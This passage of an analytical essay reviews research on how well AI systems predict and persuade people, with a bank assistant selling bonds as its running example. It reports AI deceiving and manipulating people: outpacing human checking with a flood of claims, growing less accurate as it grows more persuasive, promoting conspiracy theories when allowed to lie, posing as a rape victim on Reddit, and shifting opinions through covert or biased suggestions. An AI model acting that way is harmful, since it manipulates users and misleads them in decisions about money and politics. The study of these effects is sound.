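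A conversation can also reveal things that no website records, though people are poor at noticing them. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) notes that people detect lies barely better than chance, partly because they look for the wrong signs and partly because the real ones are weak. Automated methods that analyse a speaker's words now do better than human judges.

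The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this ability in a game about hidden information, with 5,060 conversations and 35 models. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that humans were right 53 percent of the time and the best standard model about 57 percent. An open model that the researchers had trained further for the task reached up to 74 percent. If each guess was between two equally likely answers, chance alone would give 50 percent, so the humans and standard models did little better than chance, while the specially trained model did much better. Anyone can download an open model and train it, so the 74 percent result is better evidence of what a determined operator could do than of what an ordinary chatbot does.

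Gausen's talk about the institute's research, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, goes further and calls AI systems "superhuman" at extracting secrets. The claim comes from games with 16,000 people, who had an incentive to withhold information if their conversation partner was an AI. Extracting a secret differs from guessing it because the AI system can steer the conversation until the other person accidentally reveals something. By Linch's scale, though, "superhuman" would require beating the best human interrogators, not just the people who took part in a game. The players also knew their own secrets, so these results, too, compare what AI can learn about people with what other people can learn.

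### Predicting what people will answer

The idea that computers know us better than our friends do owes much to one Facebook study, *Computer-Based Personality Judgments Are More Accurate Than Those Made by Humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015). The researchers used the pages people had liked to predict their personalities. More than 86,000 people filled in a questionnaire that measured five broad traits, such as extraversion, and the researchers treated their answers as the truth. The computer's predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the questionnaire scores, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Judgements by the participants' Facebook friends reached 0.49. With about 300 likes, the computer could judge personality more accurately than a spouse.

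The researchers measured the computer's accuracy against people's own questionnaire answers, so that comparison could not have shown that the computer knew people better than they knew themselves. They also used the personality scores to predict other outcomes, and the computer's scores predicted some of these, including substance use, better than people's own questionnaire scores did. This finding is the closest to the popular claim, but it compares two sets of personality scores and doesn't test what people know about themselves directly, such as whether they smoke.

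Language models made much more detailed imitations possible. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then had a language model answer new questions as each person would. Researchers now usually call such a simulated individual a digital twin. To get a better standard of truth than a single questionnaire, Park and colleagues asked the real people the same questions twice, two weeks apart, and divided the model's accuracy by each person's consistency. A score of 1 would mean that the model predicted a person's answers as accurately as the person repeated them two weeks later.

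*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that, on a long-running survey of American attitudes, the model scored 0.83 when given only the two-hour interview and 0.86 when given both the interview and survey answers. A model given only basic demographic facts about each person, such as age and sex, scored 0.74, which is 0.09 lower than the score with the interview alone.

Later twins use more data but are about as accurate. Toubia and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions each, covering personality, reasoning, economic preferences and reactions to prices. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), twins built from these answers were right 71.7 percent of the time, or 87.7 percent of the human benchmark. These figures imply that the participants repeated their own earlier answers about 82 percent of the time. So a participant's answer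 now would predict their answer next month better than the twin would.

A system could in principle predict people's answers better than their own previous answers do. Suppose a person has a settled opinion on a yes-or-no question but gives the other answer 10 percent of the time, out of carelessness or on a whim. Two of their answers will then agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while a system that knew the settled opinion would predict each answer correctly 90 percent of the time. The twins score ten points below people's own consistency and even further below a score like that.

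Even 72 percent accuracy can overstate how well a digital twin represents a particular person. If 80 percent of people answer yes to a question, a model that always answers yes is right 80 percent of the time without using any information about the individual. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a large set of tests of digital twins, therefore also measured whether the twins captured differences between people. The average correlation between a twin's answers and the real person's was only 0.20, so the twins accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in people's answers. Rich personal information made the answers only modestly more accurate than those of the same language model without it.

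More recent work has not overturned this. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's questionnaire answers from their writing, and then whether a model could imitate someone when given that person's true personality profile. In many of the tests, the models' answers stayed close to the average person's or to the model's own default pattern of answers. Their average error could be low even when they missed what was distinctive about the individual. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits. It dates from 2023, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

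### From answers to behaviour

Digital twins seem to be worse at predicting what people do than what they say. In Park and colleagues' study, the score fell to 0.66 for economic games, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger. Toubia and colleagues' questions included versions of well-known experiments on judgement, such as whether rewording the same options changes people's choices. The twins reproduced about half of the behavioural effects the researchers evaluated.

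A company might want to test its sales pitches on simulated customers before using them on real ones. Those experiments show why that would be risky at present, since they measure how wording affects people's choices. If twins often miss such effects even on average across a group, they are unlikely to predict reliably which wording will work on one customer. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* similarly argues that, in research, good predictions of people's answers don't show how many real measurements a twin could replace.

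The published twins also drew on unusually good data, because their subjects sat through long interviews or answered hundreds of questions for researchers, which few customers would do for a bank. *Synthetic Personalities* noted in June 2026 that published work lacked twins built from the uneven records companies already hold, such as loyalty scheme data and repeated customer surveys. Such records may predict someone's politics less well than a two-hour interview, but five years of bank statements might be better for predicting whether a customer will cancel a bond. The customer's own forecast might be as unreliable as the students' were about the flowers.

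AI systems could well predict some behaviour better than people can predict it themselves, particularly where people flatter themselves and the system has a long record of what they actually did. The digital-twin results don't show that AI systems can do this in general.

### Predicting what will change someone

Predicting persuasion is harder than predicting behaviour, because the effect of a message on one person is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe the second. If the assistant makes an emotional pitch and the saver buys, the assistant still doesn't know whether the saver would have bought after a dry list of rates, or after no pitch at all. The saver can't tell either, which is one reason people misjudge what moved them. Researchers get round the problem by comparing groups, giving some people a message tailored to them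 and others a general one.

The gain from tailoring a message depends partly on how much people differ in what persuades them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pitch about safety moves half of savers by 8 points on a 100-point scale and the other half by 2, while a pitch about returns does the reverse. Giving everyone the same pitch would move them by 5 points on average. A system that always chose the right pitch for each saver would move them by 8. One that chose correctly 74 percent of the time would move them by about 6.4, and one that chose correctly 57 percent of the time by about 5.4. If the safety pitch moved every saver by 5 points and the returns pitch moved every saver by 4, even perfect knowledge of each saver would add nothing, because the safety pitch would work best for everyone.

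*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that personal data helps AI persuade people. In the study, 900 people debated a political or social question online for about ten minutes, either with another person or with GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received a few facts about the participant, such as age, gender, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts had 81 percent higher odds than a human opponent of increasing the participant's agreement. If the human succeeded half the time, GPT-4 would succeed about 64 percent of the time. Without the facts, GPT-4's advantage over humans was much smaller and could have been due to chance. The same facts did not clearly make human opponents more persuasive.

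This result would be worrying if it held generally, because half a dozen facts that any website can collect were enough to make a difference. But other experiments have found much smaller effects. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models*, gave more than 8,000 people political messages that GPT-4 had written, some of them fitted to the reader's characteristics. Overall, the fitted messages were not significantly more persuasive than the others. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Theories of Political Persuasion Using AI*, found that messages adapted to a person's traits and beliefs changed minds, but not much more than a single generic message did. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' far larger experiments on political persuasion, personalisation added less than one percentage point on average.

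It isn't clear whether the gain is small because people mostly respond to the same messages or because models can't yet tell who will respond to what. The next model could overcome the second limit but not the first. In an older experiment, *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested political advertisements on one group and used the results to choose which one to show to each person in another. When all the advertisements concerned the same policy, choosing in this way was about 70 percent more effective than the alternatives, though mainly for one of the two policies they studied. This suggests that people do differ in what persuades them, but choosing by a single characteristic, such as party, worked as well as combining several.

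The skill that models showed in AISI's game would also give a persuader little control, even if it carried over to choosing messages, which is a generous assumption. If a persuader wrote 20 variants of a message for the person who catches 90 percent of manipulative messages, and sent the one it expected to work, Iyengar's formula gives a success rate of about 13 percent with the best standard model's accuracy and 24 percent with the specially trained model's, compared with 10 percent for a message chosen at random. Doubling the success rate would be worth a great deal to a company with millions of customers, but each customer would still reject about three in four of these messages.

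These experiments used short conversations or single messages, mostly about politics, and the strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable than GPT-4. An assistant that someone uses every day for a year could try a slightly different approach each week and watch what works. It would still never see both outcomes of any one pitch, but it would gather far more evidence about that person than ten minutes and six facts provide. Gausen also points out that influence can build up over repeated exposure. The short experiments can't rule out a large advantage for a long-term assistant, though they don't support assuming one.

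### Knowing the crowd

A shopkeeper who had read about the stocking experiment would know something about the customers that none of them knew, and could sell more of an expensive pair by putting it on the right, without knowing anything about any individual customer. A company that runs an assistant for millions of people has the same advantage and far more evidence. It can test different pitches on random groups, see which one sells the most bonds, and use that one on everybody, while each user sees only one conversation.

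This makes the premise about prediction more plausible than the digital-twin studies suggest. A system that knows how people in general respond to a message can, without knowing much about them individually, predict their responses better than they can when they are mistaken about themselves, as the students were about the flowers. Large companies can already do this for choices that many people make in similar ways, and advertisers did it long before language models.

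From group knowledge, however, the company can learn only which pitch works best on average, not which one will get past a particular person who is on guard. The strong conclusion, that a yes shows nothing about what the person wants, requires something close to that knowledge of the individual. Research to late 2026 doesn't show that AI systems have it about ordinary users, but it does show that almost anybody can now find out a great deal about a person who has left a long trail online, for about the price of a pair of shoes. The operator best placed to combine group knowledge with knowledge of individuals would be one that holds detailed records on its users, talks to them often and is free to experiment on them. A bank with a popular assistant could meet all three conditions.

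## How persuasive are AI systems now, and what makes them so?

AI systems already change people's opinions more than skilled human persuaders do, at least in typed conversations with strangers who have agreed to take part. They do so without the detailed knowledge of individuals that the argument against consent, notice and choice assumes. The best evidence comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people and registered each design in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards.

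### Contests with human persuaders

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and then rated it again. A typical conversation took six exchanges and 14 minutes. Participants were randomly assigned either a human persuader or a leading AI model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and did not know which they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The researchers measured persuasion as the average shift in agreement, in percentage points, compared with the control group.

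The study compared the AI with skilled, motivated people as well as a random group of laypeople. The skilled groups were the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 56 elite debaters, and 19 professional canvassers hired from a fundraising firm at £140 an hour. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the policy issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Everyone except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which grew with their effect relative to the AI's.

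| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI's effect was about 13 points, and even the debaters' effect was only about two-thirds as large. AI was more persuasive than the humans on all ten issues, and the researchers found no reliable evidence that any individual human could match its average. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group. These figures look more dramatic than the average shifts partly because even a small move across the middle of the scale counts as a conversion.

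Surprisingly, the canvassers as a group did no better than laypeople who had done well in an online tournament, even though the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations with members of the public. Their skill may depend on being seen and heard, or on getting a stranger to stop and listen. A typed chat with a paid participant requires none of that, so AI beating canvassers at it doesn't show that AI could do their job.

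### Donations, and how long the effects last

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers or, in the control group, to an AI about something else. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The 14.7-pence difference is fairly precise, but the ratio is much less so because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

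Linch objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may be weak evidence about larger donations. That seems right, especially since the participants had just received the money. Someone deciding what to do with several months' salary has far more reason to be careful.

Most of the effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the researchers asked participants for their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation study, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected how much of it participants donated.

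This is reassuring about people's settled beliefs, though repeated conversations might sustain an effect, and the follow-up did not test that. It is less reassuring about decisions that are hard to reverse, since an assistant selling a five-year bond needs the saver to stay enthusiastic only until they sign.

### Winning by volume

After the first experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for coaching. A tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written in their place at any point. After eight hours with the tool, they wrote somewhat longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims. But their effect rose by only one point, which could have been chance. The AI's effect was 6.0 points larger than theirs in the experiment before coaching and 4.1 points larger in the one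 afterwards.

The researchers also tested the AI when it was held to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply and began almost at once, whereas the debaters had written 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. Under these limits, the AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7.

Per message, the AI argued about as well as a coached elite debater. Its advantage came from throughput, the amount a persuader writes in a given time. Because the researchers limited length and speed together, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

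With its extra words, the AI made more factual claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation at full speed compared with about 12 under the limits. Participants rated the limited AI about 12 points lower out of 100 on both the strength of its arguments and how much they felt they had learned from it, but only about 7 points lower on how well they felt it understood them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. A correlation across 13 groups is weaker evidence than the handicap experiment, but it supports the same conclusion.

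Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why more claims persuade people more. Each claim may add a little, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. A longer list is also more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular listener. If that is the reason, an assistant doesn't need to predict which argument will work on a saver. It can use all of them, provided the saver keeps listening, as these participants mostly did for a quarter of an hour.

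### Too many claims to check

By a rough calculation, participants had less than ten seconds for each of the AI's 37 claims, including the time they spent typing replies. The AI sent them about 1,900 words over six or seven exchanges, which would take eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute. In a 14-minute conversation, that leaves six minutes for replying and weighing the claims.

So the evaluation assumption can fail even if the AI has no deep model of the person and has found no weakness specific to them. If the AI writes quickly, a person who tries to keep up can run out of time to evaluate what it says.

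The participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as closely associated as accurate ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot.

Human speed would not have solved this problem. If each claim takes two minutes to check, even 12 claims take 24 minutes, which is longer than the whole conversation. The debaters' listeners had less to check, but they couldn't check everything either. A saver, unlike the participants, doesn't have to decide within 14 minutes, but an assistant designed to sell has no incentive to point this out.

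A more charitable interpretation is that it can be reasonable to change your mind after hearing 37 relevant facts, and that 37 facts should probably change it more than 12 do. Whether people are judging the facts or merely giving way to them depends partly on whether they are easier to persuade of true claims than of false ones.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI argued either for or against the theory, and its instructions allowed it to lie. It could substantially raise or lower people's belief, and arguing for the truth gave it no consistent advantage. Participants trusted AI more, and found the model more informative, when it had argued for the conspiracy. A person's agreement after such a conversation is therefore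 weak evidence that the claim is true.

The truth did have some advantages. Very large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued against the theory, and later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments. Telling the model to give only accurate information also made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. But a correction helps only people who receive one, and in the saver's case it would have to come from the same assistant that made the sales pitch.

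### What makes a model more persuasive

The handicap experiment compared AI with humans. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which 76,977 people in Britain talked to 19 models about 707 political issues, compared AI systems with one another. They show how much each of several changes adds to a model's effect:

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Having a conversation instead of sending one 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
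| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Personalising the arguments | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in their post-training, the further training a company gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text. The researchers estimate that even a hundredfold increase in computing power would add slightly less persuasiveness than that difference in post-training did. A company could therefore make its assistant considerably more persuasive, intentionally or not, without building a bigger model.

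Two of the psychological techniques the researchers tried worked less well than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could: reframing an issue to suit the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing", which relies on listening and exchanging personal stories. Personalisation added only a little, even when the researchers trained models on participants' views, politics and demographic details. In these experiments, giving everybody a lot of facts was more effective than tailoring the message to each person, which is how people usually picture dangerous AI persuasion.

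The models' claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. Overall, fact-checking rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on information, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. They also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and that 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent across the conditions they tested.

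When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The false claims therefore seem to be a by-product of producing so many claims, rather than what persuaded people. If so, a bank that trained its assistant only to sell bonds might end up with one that misstates their terms, even though nobody asked it to lie.

Telling newer models to concentrate on facts doesn't reliably make them more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instruction to several models and found no overall benefit. It made Claude models slightly more persuasive and GPT-4.1 clearly less so. This is compatible with the throughput finding, because telling a model to use facts is different from measuring how many it uses. But an instruction's effect on one model may not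 carry over to another.

### Outside the laboratory

AI persuasion has had few visible effects so far, though we would expect more by now if AI persuaded people this well in everyday life. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for such effects in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of that. Yet Republicans did worse than the polls predicted, by about four points in key races. Tadepalli also points to the covert influence operations that OpenAI has exposed since 2024. None of the five in OpenAI's first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread.

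The election result is poor evidence about conversational AI because AI-generated advertisements don't converse with voters, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. Tadepalli's figures on chatbot canvassing are more informative. Some campaigns used chatbots to canvass voters by text, and one reported that only 1.7 percent of the voters it contacted replied. Between 10 and 20 percent of those who replied stayed in touch with the chatbot for an hour or more.

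By those figures, a campaign that texted a million voters could expect 17,000 replies and between 1,700 and 3,400 long conversations. In Chen and colleagues' study, a conversation with a chatbot raised the share of people who supported an immigration policy by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video, though the video lasted a minute at most. If each long conversation worked as well as those in the experiment, the campaign would gain between 340 and 680 supporters, or less than one in a thousand of the people it contacted.

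Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting people's attention the hard part. Simon cites *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), which treats receiving a message and accepting it as separate steps and counts the cost of both. It estimates that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and about $100 with ordinary campaigning. The saving is useful but modest for replacing paid people with software, because reaching voters costs money in either case.

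*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research on AI persuasion measures changes of attitude under "enforced exposure". Participants have agreed to read what the AI writes, and in many studies the researchers pay them to do so. This design leaves out the difficulty of getting people to read a message in the first place, such as a text message that a voter can ignore.

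Linch reports that researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds, so getting attention was not a problem. The accounts were more persuasive than about 98 percent of human users. The same model had reached about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's own test, which used similar written arguments but no live forum. The accounts also lied about who they were, and one claimed to be a victim of rape. Ethics rules normally prevent researchers from testing anything like this, so laboratory results may understate what an unscrupulous operator could do with a willing audience.

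### The audience that assistants already have

McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that about half of American adults use chatbots and that millions of people ask them about elections. Some chatbots recommend candidates. According to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), some voters want AI to make the decision for them. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes an organisation that helps liberal candidates influence what chatbots tell voters about them. If people already seek out chatbots for political advice, the low reply rate to campaign texts may be a poor measure of the danger.

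In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested this reply with 3,160 people. Some used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of secret persuasion shifted support for the policy by about 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation shifted it by 21.

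This is the best evidence so far that an everyday assistant can't easily change its users' politics without their noticing. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

The result is less reassuring for the saver. Kalla's chatbot could try to persuade people only when the policy came up, and many people may seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. A saver who asks an assistant which product to buy has already raised the subject, wants an answer and is about to act on it. Shoppers in the sponsored-product experiments were in a similar position, and AI steered them effectively. Voters who ask a chatbot whom to vote for are also more like the saver than like Kalla's participants.

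AI systems persuade people less in the field than in the laboratory, mostly because people pay less attention. The size of the gap depends on who starts the conversation, and it is very large when a campaign texts strangers. Laboratory results are probably a better guide to how well an AI adviser persuades users who come to it with a question and a decision to make, although those users have more at stake and may be more careful.

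### Are current systems superhuman?

Tadepalli calls the leading models superhuman persuaders "on paper". Linch rates them lower, on a scale that reserves "superhuman" for systems better than the best humans on several important dimensions. In the latest assessment, Linch places them between professional and peak human ability in the laboratory, and between ordinary and professional ability in the world. One reason for the lower rating is that industries that depend on persuasion have adopted AI about as quickly as other office work, and much more slowly than software engineering. Linch thinks most researchers in the field would give the laboratory results more weight.

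By that definition, current systems aren't superhuman. In text conversations between strangers about policy or a small donation, they have beaten every group of humans that researchers have tested them against. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than their debaters and canvassers, and that a friend or a family doctor has influence that a stranger lacks. Nobody has shown that AI beats the best humans at building trust over years, persuading people face to face or leading a political movement.

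The handicap experiment supports the same conclusion. A system with a superhuman understanding of what moves people should have beaten coached debaters even at 55 words a message, but the AI only drew with them. However, an AI system selling bonds doesn't have to write at human speed. The experiments also ended in May 2026, so they don't cover later models, and the two versions of GPT-4o show that persuasiveness can rise sharply between versions.

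## Does telling people about the influence protect them?

A very persuasive assistant would be less worrying if a short notice could cancel its advantage. Notices are easy to provide and let people keep using the product. In experiments, their effects range from nothing detectable to a reduction in influence of more than three-quarters, and much depends on what information they contain.

### Labels that name an AI author

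According to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*, lawmakers have called for labels on AI-generated content partly because people struggle to tell it from human writing, which helps covert influence campaigns. The experiment behind the brief, reported in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a label makes the content less persuasive. The researchers showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

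The messages raised support by 9.74 points out of 100 on average. About 92 percent of the people who saw a label believed it, but the AI label did not significantly change how much their support shifted. Compared with no label, it could plausibly have reduced the shift by as much as 1.7 points or increased it by as much as 2.0. Even a 1.7-point reduction would have removed less than a fifth of the messages' effect.

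Some details of the study's design may have helped the AI persuade people. "Expert AI model" is more flattering than most labels, and the researchers chose policies on which few people have firm views. The data are also from July 2024. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found the same result in conversations, so it probably doesn't depend on one study's design.

The readers may still have judged well. If a message gives good reasons for a policy, they are equally good whoever wrote them. A reader should discount the message only if AI authorship makes its claims less reliable, and readers can't tell from the label whether it does. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that, for this reason, disclosing the source may do especially little to change the effect of messages built on facts and logic.

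Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that labeling content as AI-generated made it seem less accurate but had only limited effects beyond that. This would be useful if it happened mainly with false content, but Lin and Zhang found the opposite in *Visible sources and invisible risks*. They asked 433 people in China to rate the credibility of eight social media posts about food safety and disease, four true and four false, all written by GPT-4. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a red notice saying that the content had been detected as AI-generated. The notice lowered the credibility of the true posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of the false ones.

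Lin and Zhang suggest that readers associate machines with objectivity, which helps false claims that sound factual, while true explanations lose the authority of a human expert. A simpler possible explanation is that the notice made readers less sure of their own judgement. The researchers had chosen true posts that a pilot group found credible and false posts that it found hard to believe, so less confident readers would have rated both kinds closer to the middle of the scale. Either way, the notice made readers worse at telling true from false. The study used only eight posts, which is too few to show that this happens generally, and most Western studies have found that AI labels simply lower people's opinion of the content.

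Knowing that the speaker is an AI matters far more when the message depends on who is speaking. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) mentions scams in which criminals clone the voice of a family member, pretend to have kidnapped them and demand a ransom. Learning that the voice is artificial tells a parent almost everything they need to know, but someone who is told that their savings assistant is an AI probably learns nothing useful.

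### Notices about tailoring

A notice that a message is personalised looks more useful, because it reveals something about how the persuader chose the message. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested such a notice on political advertisements that had run on Facebook in the UK. They used a language model to find advertisements whose wording suited each participant's openness to experience, a personality trait. On half of these, a pop-up warned participants that the text seemed tailored to appeal to them, and it stayed on the screen until they closed it.

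In three studies of 432 to 669 participants each, people rated the matched advertisements more persuasive than the others, and the pop-up did not meaningfully change this advantage. The studies were large enough that they would very probably have detected even a 5 percent reduction. In the last two studies, the researchers explained microtargeting in the instructions and tested whether participants had understood them, so ignorance of the practice doesn't explain the result. However, participants rated how persuasive each advertisement seemed to them, and people can be wrong about what persuades them.

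In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) measured decisions in a setting close to the saver's. They asked 240 Americans with some investing experience to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discuss the ranking with GPT-5.4, and then rank the companies again. The companies were real but anonymous, and participants could read a case for and against each. The researchers assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings to argue for, regardless of what the participant thought. For half of the participants, the AI also tied its arguments to facts about their lives, such as their job, income or household. The evidence it could use was the same for everyone.

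Participants changed their ranking more often with this tailoring (59.2 percent, compared with 35.0 percent without it) and moved further towards the AI's ranking. The researchers separately tested adapting the AI's manner of speaking to the participant's personality, which had no reliable effect.

Nobody told the participants about the tailoring, but they noticed it. On a seven-point scale, they rated how far the advice drew on their own situation at 5.6 on average, against 3.4 in the group without tailoring. They also felt more influenced. Yet they did not rate the AI as more trustworthy, intelligent or correct, so a better opinion of the AI doesn't seem to explain why they moved towards its ranking. People who started furthest from that ranking moved towards it the most, partly because they had the most room to move, even though they were less inclined to think it was right.

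Rahman and colleagues conclude that recognising influence is different from resisting it. The experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, that awareness did not give people enough protection to cancel the effect of tailoring. Awareness may still have given some protection. The experiment had no group that received tailored arguments without being able to notice the tailoring, and tailoring might have worked even better on such people.

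The tailoring in this experiment could not, on average, have led people to the ranking that suited them best, because the AI used the same kinds of facts to support whichever ranking the researchers had assigned. Tailored advice can be better in other cases, since someone's income and age affect which investments suit them.

The choices were hypothetical, and tailoring did not make people say they were more likely to invest in the company the AI favoured. The researchers had also chosen companies that were about equally attractive, and people may easily change how they rank such options. This could be why tailoring had a larger effect here than in the political experiments, where it added less than one point. But savers often choose between similar products, and a commission can most easily decide what an assistant recommends when the products are similar. The data needed for tailoring are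 also becoming available. Rahman and colleagues note that since June 2026 ChatGPT has let users connect their financial accounts to get personalised answers.

### Warnings of bias

Telling the saver about the commission is a third kind of notice, long used with human advisers. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) cites older research showing that this can backfire, including a 2005 paper by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore on the perverse effects of disclosing conflicts of interest. People may still give the biased advice too much weight. They may even feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust, perhaps because refusing it looks like an accusation once the adviser has admitted to a commission.

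Disclosure can leave people worse off than silence if it leads the adviser to exaggerate more. Suppose an adviser who keeps quiet about a commission overstates the value of a bond by £100, and the customer believes it. An adviser who has disclosed the commission expects customers to be sceptical and overstates the value by £200. If the customer subtracts only £60, they are now wrong by £140 instead of £100. An AI system could produce the same result without any intention to compensate for the notice. If a company trained its assistant to increase sales to customers who had seen the notice, the assistant would end up using whatever pitch sold best to them.

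In the best-known test of warnings about AI bias, 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an AI that suggested how to continue their sentences, and the suggestions favoured one side (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*). Participants' own attitudes moved towards that side, and most of them noticed neither the bias nor its effect on them. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

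This surprised the researchers because similar warnings had protected people from misinformation in earlier studies, as Williams-Ceci explains in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. One difference is that readers can reject a false claim once they recognise it, whereas people who accept a suggestion while writing have made the argument themselves. They cannot tell from a warning which of their current opinions came from the assistant. The suggestions also had more influence on people who wrote with them than on people who only read them, which fits this explanation.

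Warnings that an AI was biased towards the party people opposed did reduce its influence in one experiment. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that trade deficits make a country poorer. Before GPT-4.1 tried to change their minds, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning added a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

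Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less. Among people who had held the belief strongly, the share who gave it up completely dropped from 34 to 22 percent. The warned participants stayed engaged, writing more and arguing back more than the others did.

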